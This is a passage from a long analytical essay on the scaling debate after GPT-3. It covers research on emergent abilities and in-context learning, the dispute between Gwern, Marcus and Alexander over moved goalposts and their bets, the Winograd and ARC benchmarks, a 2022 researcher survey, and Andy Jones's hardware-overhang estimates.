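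His forecasts had mixed success. In the 2020 thread he expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning for practical use, but most people now use language models by typing a request. This works partly because developers have already fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. In the 2021 essay he predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. That forecast has failed, since mathematics and programming are now among the models' strengths. But much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and he had been writing about enlarging models trained to predict text.

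### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave dxu's phase changes a name and a definition. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. Their examples included GPT-3's arithmetic and many tasks from BIG-Bench.

They also reported a later result on WiC, a test of word senses that had one of the flattest curves in the 2020 argument. GPT-3 had scored 49.4% on it, no better than guessing, and nostalgebraist had put it first on his list of levelled-off tasks. OpenAI had tried several phrasings and suggested that GPT-3 might be failing because it reads text in only one direction. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction and took about eight times as much compute to train, scored above chance. On this task, dxu's second explanation,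 that the model had been too small, was right. GPT-3 itself may also have been capable of a higher score. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that someone had closed half the gap on WiC just by rewording the prompt.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁴. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 6% to 24% to 66%, so steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in the score.

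Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the curves became smooth, and with larger test sets even the small models did measurably better than chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers could also make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

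By the same formula, the rise in GPT-3's score on three-digit addition from under 10% to 80% would mean that accuracy per digit rose from at most 56% to about 95% on sums with four-digit answers. That is still a large gain, but the smaller model would no longer appear almost unable to add. The formula's assumption that digits are independent is crude, since one missed carry can make two digits wrong.

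The choice of metric does not fully explain away emergence. For many purposes a nearly correct sum is useless, so a jump in fully correct answers can matter even if the underlying skill grew gradually. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under metrics that gave partial credit.

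### What later work found about learning from examples

Experiments after 2020 gave each side of the few-shot dispute some support. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in few-shot prompts with random ones. Across a dozen models, including GPT-3, performance on many classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell. The models apparently used the examples mostly to learn the format, the kind of text and the possible answers, which the random answers didn't change. This is close to nostalgebraist's view that the prompt identifies a task the model already knows.

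Jerry Wei and colleagues found a limit to that explanation in 2023. They reversed all the labels in the prompt, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and used the labels' normal meanings. The largest models followed the prompt, which they could not have done simply by recognising a familiar task. This ability to override earlier knowledge grew with model size, as the enthusiasts of 2020 would have hoped.

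GPT-3's short context window limited how much it could learn from a prompt. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post wanted to try a window of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that length in 2024, and Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues gave it hundreds or thousands of examples. Scores on many tasks kept rising well beyond the few dozen examples that fit in GPT-3's window, and the model could learn to override biases from its training. The flat curve that nostalgebraist saw on SuperGLUE therefore does not apply to prompting in general.

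Translating a language with almost no presence on the web is a stricter test than translating French. Google reported that Gemini could translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar book in its prompt. Seth Aycock and colleagues examined this kind of result in a 2025 paper and found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar.

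In 2025, Adrian de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is learning by the standard mathematical definition, but that it generalises poorly. After he controlled for memorisation and the wording of prompts, accuracy still varied widely between formally similar tasks. This is consistent with GPT-3's performance, as it could remove symbols from a word but not reverse its letters.

### Can small models predict what large ones will do?

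dxu had complained that nobody made concrete predictions, and developers have since had some success with them. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's score on part of a programming benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was accurate, although OpenAI chose which results to publish.

Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning models on a task often raised their scores above chance at a smaller model size than prompting did. By tracking how that size changed as they added training examples, they could sometimes predict an ability in models with up to four times as much compute. This supports nostalgebraist's case for fine-tuning models when testing them, the equivalent of putting food at the end of the maze. But a fourfold increase is small compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used about a hundred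 times as much compute.

Predictions of task performance remain generally unreliable. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in 2025 and found that benchmark scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely. Schaeffer and other colleagues identified one cause in multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, and scaling laws for the loss don't predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers.

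Chance in training also matters. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small networks, changing only the random starting point. On tasks where ability seemed to jump with size, some copies learned the skill and others of the same size did not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size, so anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on luck. The GPT-3 results come from a single model of each size.

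## The charge that sceptics moved the goalposts

nostalgebraist admired the GPT models and objected mainly to one paper about them. Gwern had a larger quarrel, with established experts who, as he remembered it, had spent years explaining why deep learning would stall. The usual name for what he accused them of is moving the goalposts, or replacing a test of intelligence after a machine has passed it in order to keep a sceptical conclusion. But in the part of *The Scaling Hypothesis* headed "Critiquing the Critics" he makes four separate charges, and they are not equally well founded.

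### Gwern's four charges

He says that sceptics made no predictions that could be proved false. In his view, anyone still certain that general intelligence is decades away should say whether they predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do, and which task or number would change their mind. In a footnote from December 2020, he adds that almost no researcher would go on record about what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

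Gwern also says that sceptics discounted each success once it had happened. Some claimed to have expected GPT-3 all along and found it boring, and others called such models "just" a lot of multiplication or memorised web pages. He replies that any successful explanation of intelligence has to end in parts that are not intelligent, because otherwise the intelligence of the parts would still need explaining. This answers the objection that the models are "just" multiplication, but it doesn't show that any particular system is intelligent. His example, taken from Moravec, is the chess computer Deep Blue. Garry Kasparov sensed an alien intelligence in its play, and Moravec predicted that the engineers who knew such machines best would be the last to admit they had minds. Hardly anyone now believes that Deep Blue had a mind, so its engineers seem to have been right not to credit it with one.

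His other two charges are about conduct. He writes that experts who warned between 2014 and 2016 of hype and a coming "AI winter" were wrong, and that few admitted it. He also says their calm was a matter of tone rather than prediction. He compares that calm to a 1940 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which told readers to stop losing sleep over the atomic bomb when the British bomb project had already begun.

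Gwern names almost none of the people he accuses and quotes none of their warnings, so a reader can't check how confident they were. Experts did give numbers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Gwern's own complaint about such figures is that the people giving them had no coherent idea of how AI progresses. Tone is a poor guide to who is right, because people sound equally calm when they dismiss real dangers and imaginary ones.

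### No fire alarm for general intelligence

Gwern explains why so few people were alarmed by GPT-3 with a phrase borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeps into a room where students are filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look at others to see whether they should worry, and the others are also trying to look calm. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of fire than as a signal that everyone hears at once, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

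He thought that no event would do this for general AI, partly because even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Yudkowsky had once asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that no system would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which the best result was then 50% to 60%. The forecast was only narrowly correct, as language models reached about 70% in early 2019 and 90% by the end of that year.

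If Yudkowsky is right, most experts would be calm whether general AI was five years away or fifty. Their calm is therefore no reason for reassurance, but it isn't evidence that general AI is close either, so Gwern needed his scaling curves to make that case.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

Gwern singles out the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for making excuses. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who often work together, think that a reliable system needs explicit models of the world. Marcus has also long wanted to combine neural networks with rules for manipulating symbols. In January 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It could not work out how many trophies there are when one is added to two, or which language a person from Hamburg speaks. Marcus concluded that learning from text alone had failed despite every advantage, and that it was time to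 consider investing in other approaches.

In August, after GPT-3's release, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported similar failures in the larger model in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one prompt, someone with a cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 writes fluently but grasps the world too poorly for anyone to trust its output.

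They were open about their methods. OpenAI had promised them access and never provided it, so they relied on a stranger from Twitter, tried about 150 prompts and published them all. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that it handled well. Their results show that GPT-3 makes absurd mistakes, but not how often. That may be enough to justify a warning about trusting it, since a system that occasionally and unpredictably makes absurd mistakes needs constant checking. It is much weaker evidence that bigger models of the same kind will never acquire the missing knowledge.

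### Alexander's rerun of the old prompts

In June 2022 Scott Alexander accused Marcus of repeating a cycle: someone releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails, a bigger model succeeds at them, and he finds slightly harder ones. *My Bet* tested this by giving the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander scored it at 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It got some of the remaining prompts right when he reworded them as plain questions.

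Some people suspected that OpenAI was correcting published failures by hand. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation that GPT-3 used to answer with nonsense, but now gave the same sensible answer to every time. Alexander had guarded against such corrections by also trying a new example similar to each prompt, and he found no sign of them.

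Davis's better objection was that Alexander had retested only the failures, so his method could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model never improves but answers any such prompt sensibly half the time, by luck. If it is retested on six prompts it has failed once, it has about a 34% chance of getting at least four right. Davis gave the newer model the full set of 2020 questions and found fewer wild answers, some new mistakes, and a far smaller gain than Alexander had found. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no sign that the models had begun to understand the world.

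Marcus also denied moving the goalposts. He wrote that his were all in *Rebooting AI*, a book he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. His record partly supports him. In 2014 he proposed, in *The New Yorker*, a test in which a program watches any television show and answers questions about it. The cookie and trophy prompts of 2020 were far easier, but he had presented failure on them as evidence that something was missing. That doesn't commit him to accepting success as proof that it was there.

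Gwern relies on the opposite asymmetry. He argues that a good answer proves a model has some knowledge, but a bad answer doesn't prove the model lacks it, because a better prompt might bring it out. Both points are sound, so short lists of prompts settle very little. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 later passed 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. That refutes anyone who thought those particular problems were out of reach, but Marcus had made a broader claim.

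### What each would bet on

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected the same. He argued from how reasoning improved with size. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and he suggested 100 trillion for the brain, though he called that figure irresponsible. On these numbers, a network 100,000 times smaller than a brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. He could not see why anyone would conclude from this that a brain-sized network would fail. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. Young children have all the parts of an adult brain, so he thought such mistakes might reflect a weaker version of adult reasoning rather than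 its absence.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus protested that he had never claimed to have proof. He regarded the failures of very expensive models as evidence that researchers should take alternatives seriously. He also pointed to BIG-Bench, whose 442 authors had just concluded that some abilities would need new approaches rather than scale alone.

The argument became clearer once both men gave probabilities. Alexander thought it 90% likely that the first general AI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He put the chance that this would happen without deliberately added symbolic systems at 66%, and the chance that it would happen without a new paradigm at 40%. Marcus thought it 90% likely that AI needs a new paradigm and 80% likely that it needs symbol manipulation. He took Alexander's probability for symbol manipulation to be the remaining 34%, but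 that includes the 10% chance that general AI will not descend from deep learning, so Alexander's figure for added symbols was nearer 24%. They disagreed sharply about symbols but much less about the need for a new paradigm, which Alexander also thought more likely than not.

Marcus also said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was merely a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. This test may never happen, because today's systems differ from GPT-3 in much more than size.

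Some sceptics did revise their views. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker conceded that GPT-3 had proved his intuitions about what such a large network could do wrong, but denied that it was on a path to omniscience. In February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* renewed the charge against Marcus, but a commenter there wrote that Marcus is willing to admit a mistake if the person pointing it out doesn't attack him.

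### A hundred dollars on five pictures

In 2022 Alexander made a bet with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a complicated request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. Vitor thought a fix would require a real internal model of the world, and probably solving AI as a whole.

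Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- a stained-glass library scene, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven is holding a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
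- a 3D image of an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute. The terms were generous to Alexander, since a model that drew a scene correctly one time in five would have an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts.

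| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Staff of the data-labelling company Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

This time it was mostly the optimists who were careless about what counted as winning. In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won, counting three prompts as successes, but Surge's staff later accepted only one. The community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but the answer was no. Vitor conceded in 2025 but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' limitations and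 had announced results without consulting him. Alexander agreed in *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

Before the bet was over, Edwin Chen of Surge asked how well it measured understanding of images, pointing out in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the prompts were not very detailed. Marcus made a similar objection after the result in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won, but denied that success on five prompts, public for three years, showed that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. He asked 4o for a row of five figures including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times running.

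Marcus's suggestion that the old prompts had leaked into the training data is not very convincing, because 4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, including one of his own. His objection about mastery is stronger, and Alexander had already admitted that 4o failed on a longer prompt with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. But pictures like that are much harder to compose than the ones in the bet, and Marcus had not said in 2022 what level of success would count as mastery. He has since predicted that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

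Marcus has also accepted firmer terms in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet, at odds of 10 to 1, is on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Its criteria come from Marcus's earlier essays and include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Very few people could meet them, so they test exceptional ability, whereas the 2020 prompts tested the common sense of a child. But Marcus set them before the result was known, as Gwern had demanded.

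### When is it fair to change a test?

Researchers have a good reason to replace a test if a system can pass it without the ability it was supposed to measure. Their case is strongest when they found the flaw before any machine passed, or can demonstrate it in an experiment. They should also admit which claims the pass refuted and explain what success on the new test would mean. The Winograd schemas meet some of these conditions.

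Hector Levesque proposed the schemas in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each is a pair of almost identical sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The machine has to identify what "it" refers to, and changing one word changes the answer. A program that ignores that word will get one sentence in each pair right, so it scores 50% on single sentences but zero on complete pairs. In a 2012 paper, Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued that anything that answered such questions correctly was very probably doing what people would call thinking.

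The best program in a 2016 contest on Winograd schemas scored 58%. By the end of 2019 a fine-tuned model had reached 90%, and GPT-3 scored almost as well without fine-tuning. Researchers had also built WinoGrande, a much larger collection from which they tried to remove giveaway word associations. GPT-3 scored 78% on it, compared with 94% for people. In a footnote, Gwern wrote that Marcus and others were already preparing excuses for why Winograd schemas had never been a good measure of intelligence.

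"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" (2022), by Vid Kocijan, Davis, Marcus, Morgenstern and a colleague, accepted that language models had beaten the test but denied that they therefore had common sense. Gwern had predicted this response quite accurately. Still, there were good reasons to doubt the test. In 2018, before any system came near 90%, Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found that simple word associations give away the answer in about one schema in seven. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model solved both schemas in a pair, controlled for such clues, and found that models without special training did little better than chance. Davis still had a claim to retract, because he had co-written that success on the test would very probably indicate thinking. The title of the 2022 paper is an unusually plain admission that the test had failed to serve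 its purpose.

Gwern's forecast for the replacement, WinoGrande, was also good. He guessed from the graphs that models with ten trillion parameters would solve it. In February 2022 a fine-tuned Google model with 269 billion parameters scored 96%, although it was a mixture-of-experts network, a design he did not count as comparable to GPT-3.

The three ARC-AGI tests follow a more explicit policy. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first in 2019, in a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. In 2020 Gwern himself suggested using a test like it to measure what ordinary benchmarks missed in GPT-3. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The third consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the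 rules and the goal.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Under 5% (best models at launch) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published the figures for Claude Opus 5 and for the third test in "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026), "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) and "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026). People can solve every game in the third test.

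When OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first test in December 2024, Chollet called it a surprising and important advance and said that ordinary GPT models had never shown such an ability to adapt. He also gave a rule for when to stop making new tests: general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Changing the test is therefore part of the plan. The rule's weakness is that it is based only on the gaps that remain, and a system could do most human work long before the last one closes.

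The ARC scores count against both sides. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o in 2024, larger and better language models raised the score on the first test only from zero to about 5%. The large gain came with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason, so sceptics were right that scaling up GPT-3's method would not be enough. But models took five years to reach 76% on the first test, less than a year to reach 85% on the second, and under six months to reach 63% on the third. Marcus told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". That is hard to reconcile with these dates unless he meant only the returns from larger training runs on text.

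Companies also have an interest in what counts as success. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, citing a score of 99.9% achieved with software that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which the ARC Prize Foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models.

### How well did Gwern forecast?

Gwern demanded written, specific predictions, and by that standard the believers in scaling had not done well by 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admits that he knows of no such prediction for GPT-3's abilities and can't say what larger models will learn. OpenAI's researchers had predicted the loss, which is more than their critics had done, but not the abilities. Gwern was also badly wrong in his own summary of the essay, where he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to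 change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gave a longer list of his forecasts for the next two years, and he later annotated some of them. He links to an outside evaluation dated 4 October 2024, but the notes summarised here are his own and may be biased.

| Forecast | Gwern's later note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms will be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models | His most important wrong prediction | Wrong |
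| Models will gain a lot from writing out their reasoning and training on their own best answers | Still true in 2025 | Right |
| Video is the next medium that AI will master, though it may take a long time | None | Right; OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 |
| Someone will get round to generating music | Suno and Udio did | Right |
| Deep learning will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely true, though specialists deny it | Partly right; its clearest successes are on small datasets |
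| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | None | Right; a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | None | Probably wrong; Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 |
| Chinese AI is probably overrated | None on the forecast as a whole | Doubtful since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 |
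| A larger version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may or may not generalise remarkably | Unknown, because Google ended the project | Could not have failed |

Gwern's record is good on what the technology would do but poor on how companies would use it. He had expected Google and the other giants to keep their models out of sight, improving search results, while start-ups made the striking products. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its popularity panicked the giants into releasing rivals. He doesn't blame himself for missing this, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a slightly better model with a convenient web page would be. That is probably true, but a sceptic who failed to foresee GPT-3 could offer the same defence.

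The list has some of the faults that he found in others. None of the forecasts has a probability, so nobody can tell whether his confidence was justified, whereas Alexander's five can eventually be scored. His prediction that at least one big surprise would occur was almost certain to come true. He left the forecast about self-driving cars without a note, and his note on tables of data treats continued disagreement by specialists as denial. But he marked his forecast about altered images as unproven, and he acknowledged his largest error as such beside the original forecast, which he says most experts did not do with theirs.

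### What language researchers believed in 2022

Essays and bets show the views of a few people who liked to argue in public. To learn what the wider field thought, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022. They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language with computers, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. They analysed the answers of 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

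One statement, close to the scaling hypothesis, was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Only 17% agreed, but respondents on average expected 47% to. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues still thought linguistic structure was necessary.

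The month the survey opened, Gwern described scaling as a minority view whose opponents had convinced themselves that they were the minority. The survey supports both claims, at least for this field. Researchers who complained about the dominance of scaling in 2022 were therefore objecting to a view that most of their colleagues did not hold.

The 17% doesn't measure how many believed in scaling as a route to general intelligence, since the statement was only about language processing and someone could reject it over the word "any". The other 83% were not all dismissive of large models, as 57% of respondents in the same survey agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards general AI.

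## The hardware overhang: could far larger models be built at once?

Most language researchers still doubted in 2022 that scaling would solve the problems of their field. This doubt worried people whom GPT-3 had already convinced, because the computers and money for a far stronger system might already exist, and somebody could build one as soon as opinion changed. The best-known statement of this worry is *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, which the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones posted on LessWrong in late July 2020.

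Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does realise it, the resulting system is much more capable than expected. He feared that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with timelines "measured in months".

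The post claims that companies could afford much larger models and that such a model would be transformative. Jones supported the first claim with numbers but had little evidence for the second. He thought it plausible that a model 1,000 times larger would clearly outdo people at a wide range of paid work. If it didn't, there was no overhang in his sense, even if companies could afford to build the model.

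### Jones's estimates

Jones began with the price of computing. Nvidia's V100, a standard training chip, cost about $10,000, and he cautiously assumed that it performed 30 trillion operations a second. Spreading the purchase price over a year gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 gaming card could in principle perform 125 trillion operations a second, which lowers the price to about $25. Jones doubted that anyone could achieve this in practice but thought it a useful lower bound. The table applies his assumptions to GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

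| | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 364,000 | 3.64 million |
| Cost at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | $3.6 million | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
| Cost at $25 per petaflop/s-day | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |
| V100 chips, running for a year | 330 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| Training text, tokens | 300 billion | 3 trillion | About 10 trillion |

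Jones's own totals were rougher. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. He estimated that a model 1,000 times larger would cost $1 billion, which is too low by a factor of nearly four at his higher price. The largest companies could afford even the corrected figure. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and about the same on buildings and equipment. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from the market.

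Chips were a tighter limit. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter. A model 100 times larger would need a whole quarter's sales, and three companies building one at the same time would need nine months' worth. Jones admitted that Nvidia could hardly increase production within months, which was a serious problem for his timing. Google depended less on Nvidia because it designed its own chips.

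Some idle hardware certainly existed. Summit, a US government supercomputer, had 27,648 V100s and could have trained GPT-3 in four and a half days at Jones's assumed speed. Gwern notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that almost all the deep-learning research he had seen on Summit was in materials science and biology. He also claims that the world's computers and science budgets could have produced GPT-3 decades earlier. That is true only if one counts a large share of the world's computers, since the fastest supercomputer of 2010 would have needed nearly four years to train it, and the fastest of 2000 about 2,000 years.

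Jones assumed the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. He thought companies could easily collect 10 trillion tokens, since the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. He was less sure about connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500, and suspected testing new methods for this might take longer than a few months.

He was also puzzled that Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to fail at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, far below what companies could afford. Gwern replied that the estimate was very vague, and that GPT-3 had probably raised the limit by reading 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 1,024. Training GPT-4 later took about 230,000 petaflop/s-days by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI reported that the model's loss followed a curve fitted to much smaller models.

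### Gwern's answer

One reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* suggested that Google might already have trained a huge model and kept it secret, since it had invented the transformer and its researchers weren't stupid. Gwern replied that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, had no such model because they did not share OpenAI's belief in the scaling hypothesis.

Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculation, and built large models mainly when it hoped to use them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind had a module-by-module plan, Google's money, plenty of talent and a lot of private code, so it saw no need to hurry. OpenAI had much less money and was making a start-up's bet on an idea that others rejected. Gwern thought rivals could copy it fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". So while he accepted Jones's view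 of the hardware, he expected, unlike Jones, that nobody would rush to use it.

Other commenters gave commercial reasons for Google's caution. One could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for, and wondered who there could approve $15 million without a clear market. Another asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right, because better performance might not repay the cost of the extra compute. Jones accepted the 30%, but thought a company would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology. His reply assumes that the first company could keep the profits. But he had warned in the post that nothing like a drug patent protects a trained model, so competition might drive profits towards zero.

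Gwern's comment now forms much of the "Prospects" section of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, nearly word for word. Jones also asked about Tesla in the thread, and the essay dismisses Tesla's laboratory as irrelevant. When another reader compared Google with carmakers that were slow to build electric cars, Gwern replied with a joke based on St Augustine's prayer to be made chaste, but not yet. A version of the joke appears in the essay. Gwern had also influenced Jones, who wrote that his anxiety about AI first appears in his diary on 3 June 2020, with a link to Gwern's May newsletter.

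Slashdot, a technology news site, reprinted the opening of Jones's post on 28 July, and readers left 85 comments. Many thought GPT-3 was hype, and one called it a glorified auto-correct. Another expected it to attract people who used language models rather than studied them, as the Netscape browser had done for the internet. LessWrong's moderators also "curated" the post, recommending it to a wider group of subscribers. In their notice, they praised the post's many small estimates and Gwern's account of the laboratories. They had worried that the post might encourage companies to race, but decided that it added little risk.

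### Expensive to train, cheap to run

In the same thread, Gwern described a second overhang that appears after training. Training a powerful network takes millions of times more compute than running it, so anyone with the hardware to train a general intelligence already has the hardware to run many copies of it.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, while training takes about six. Training on a given number of tokens therefore takes as much computation as running the model on three times as many, whatever its size. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens. If training had taken 30 days, the same machines could have run about 35,000 copies for the next 30 days, each writing ten tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

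Jones estimated that GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar, and that a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page. The $2 figure is probably too high, because the cost of running a model depends on its parameters, and some of the extra training compute would go into more data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, 1,000 times the compute means about 125 times the parameters, or roughly 25 cents a page.

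One commenter found the gap reassuring, since an AI so expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself. Gwern answered that it wouldn't need to, because a trained model can pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. Its owner can also compress it into smaller models, build it into other systems, or let many copies search for better answers. He concluded that rapid improvement was the default for neural networks.

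That conclusion goes too far. Thousands of copies can do thousands of times as much work, but they all share the same weaknesses. Searching through many answers helps most in games and other tasks where answers can be checked. Compressed models usually lose some ability, and GPT-3's learning from prompts was limited. The low cost of copying is a good reason to expect a capable model to spread quickly through the economy, but a weaker reason to expect it to quickly become more intelligent.

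### What companies built after GPT-3

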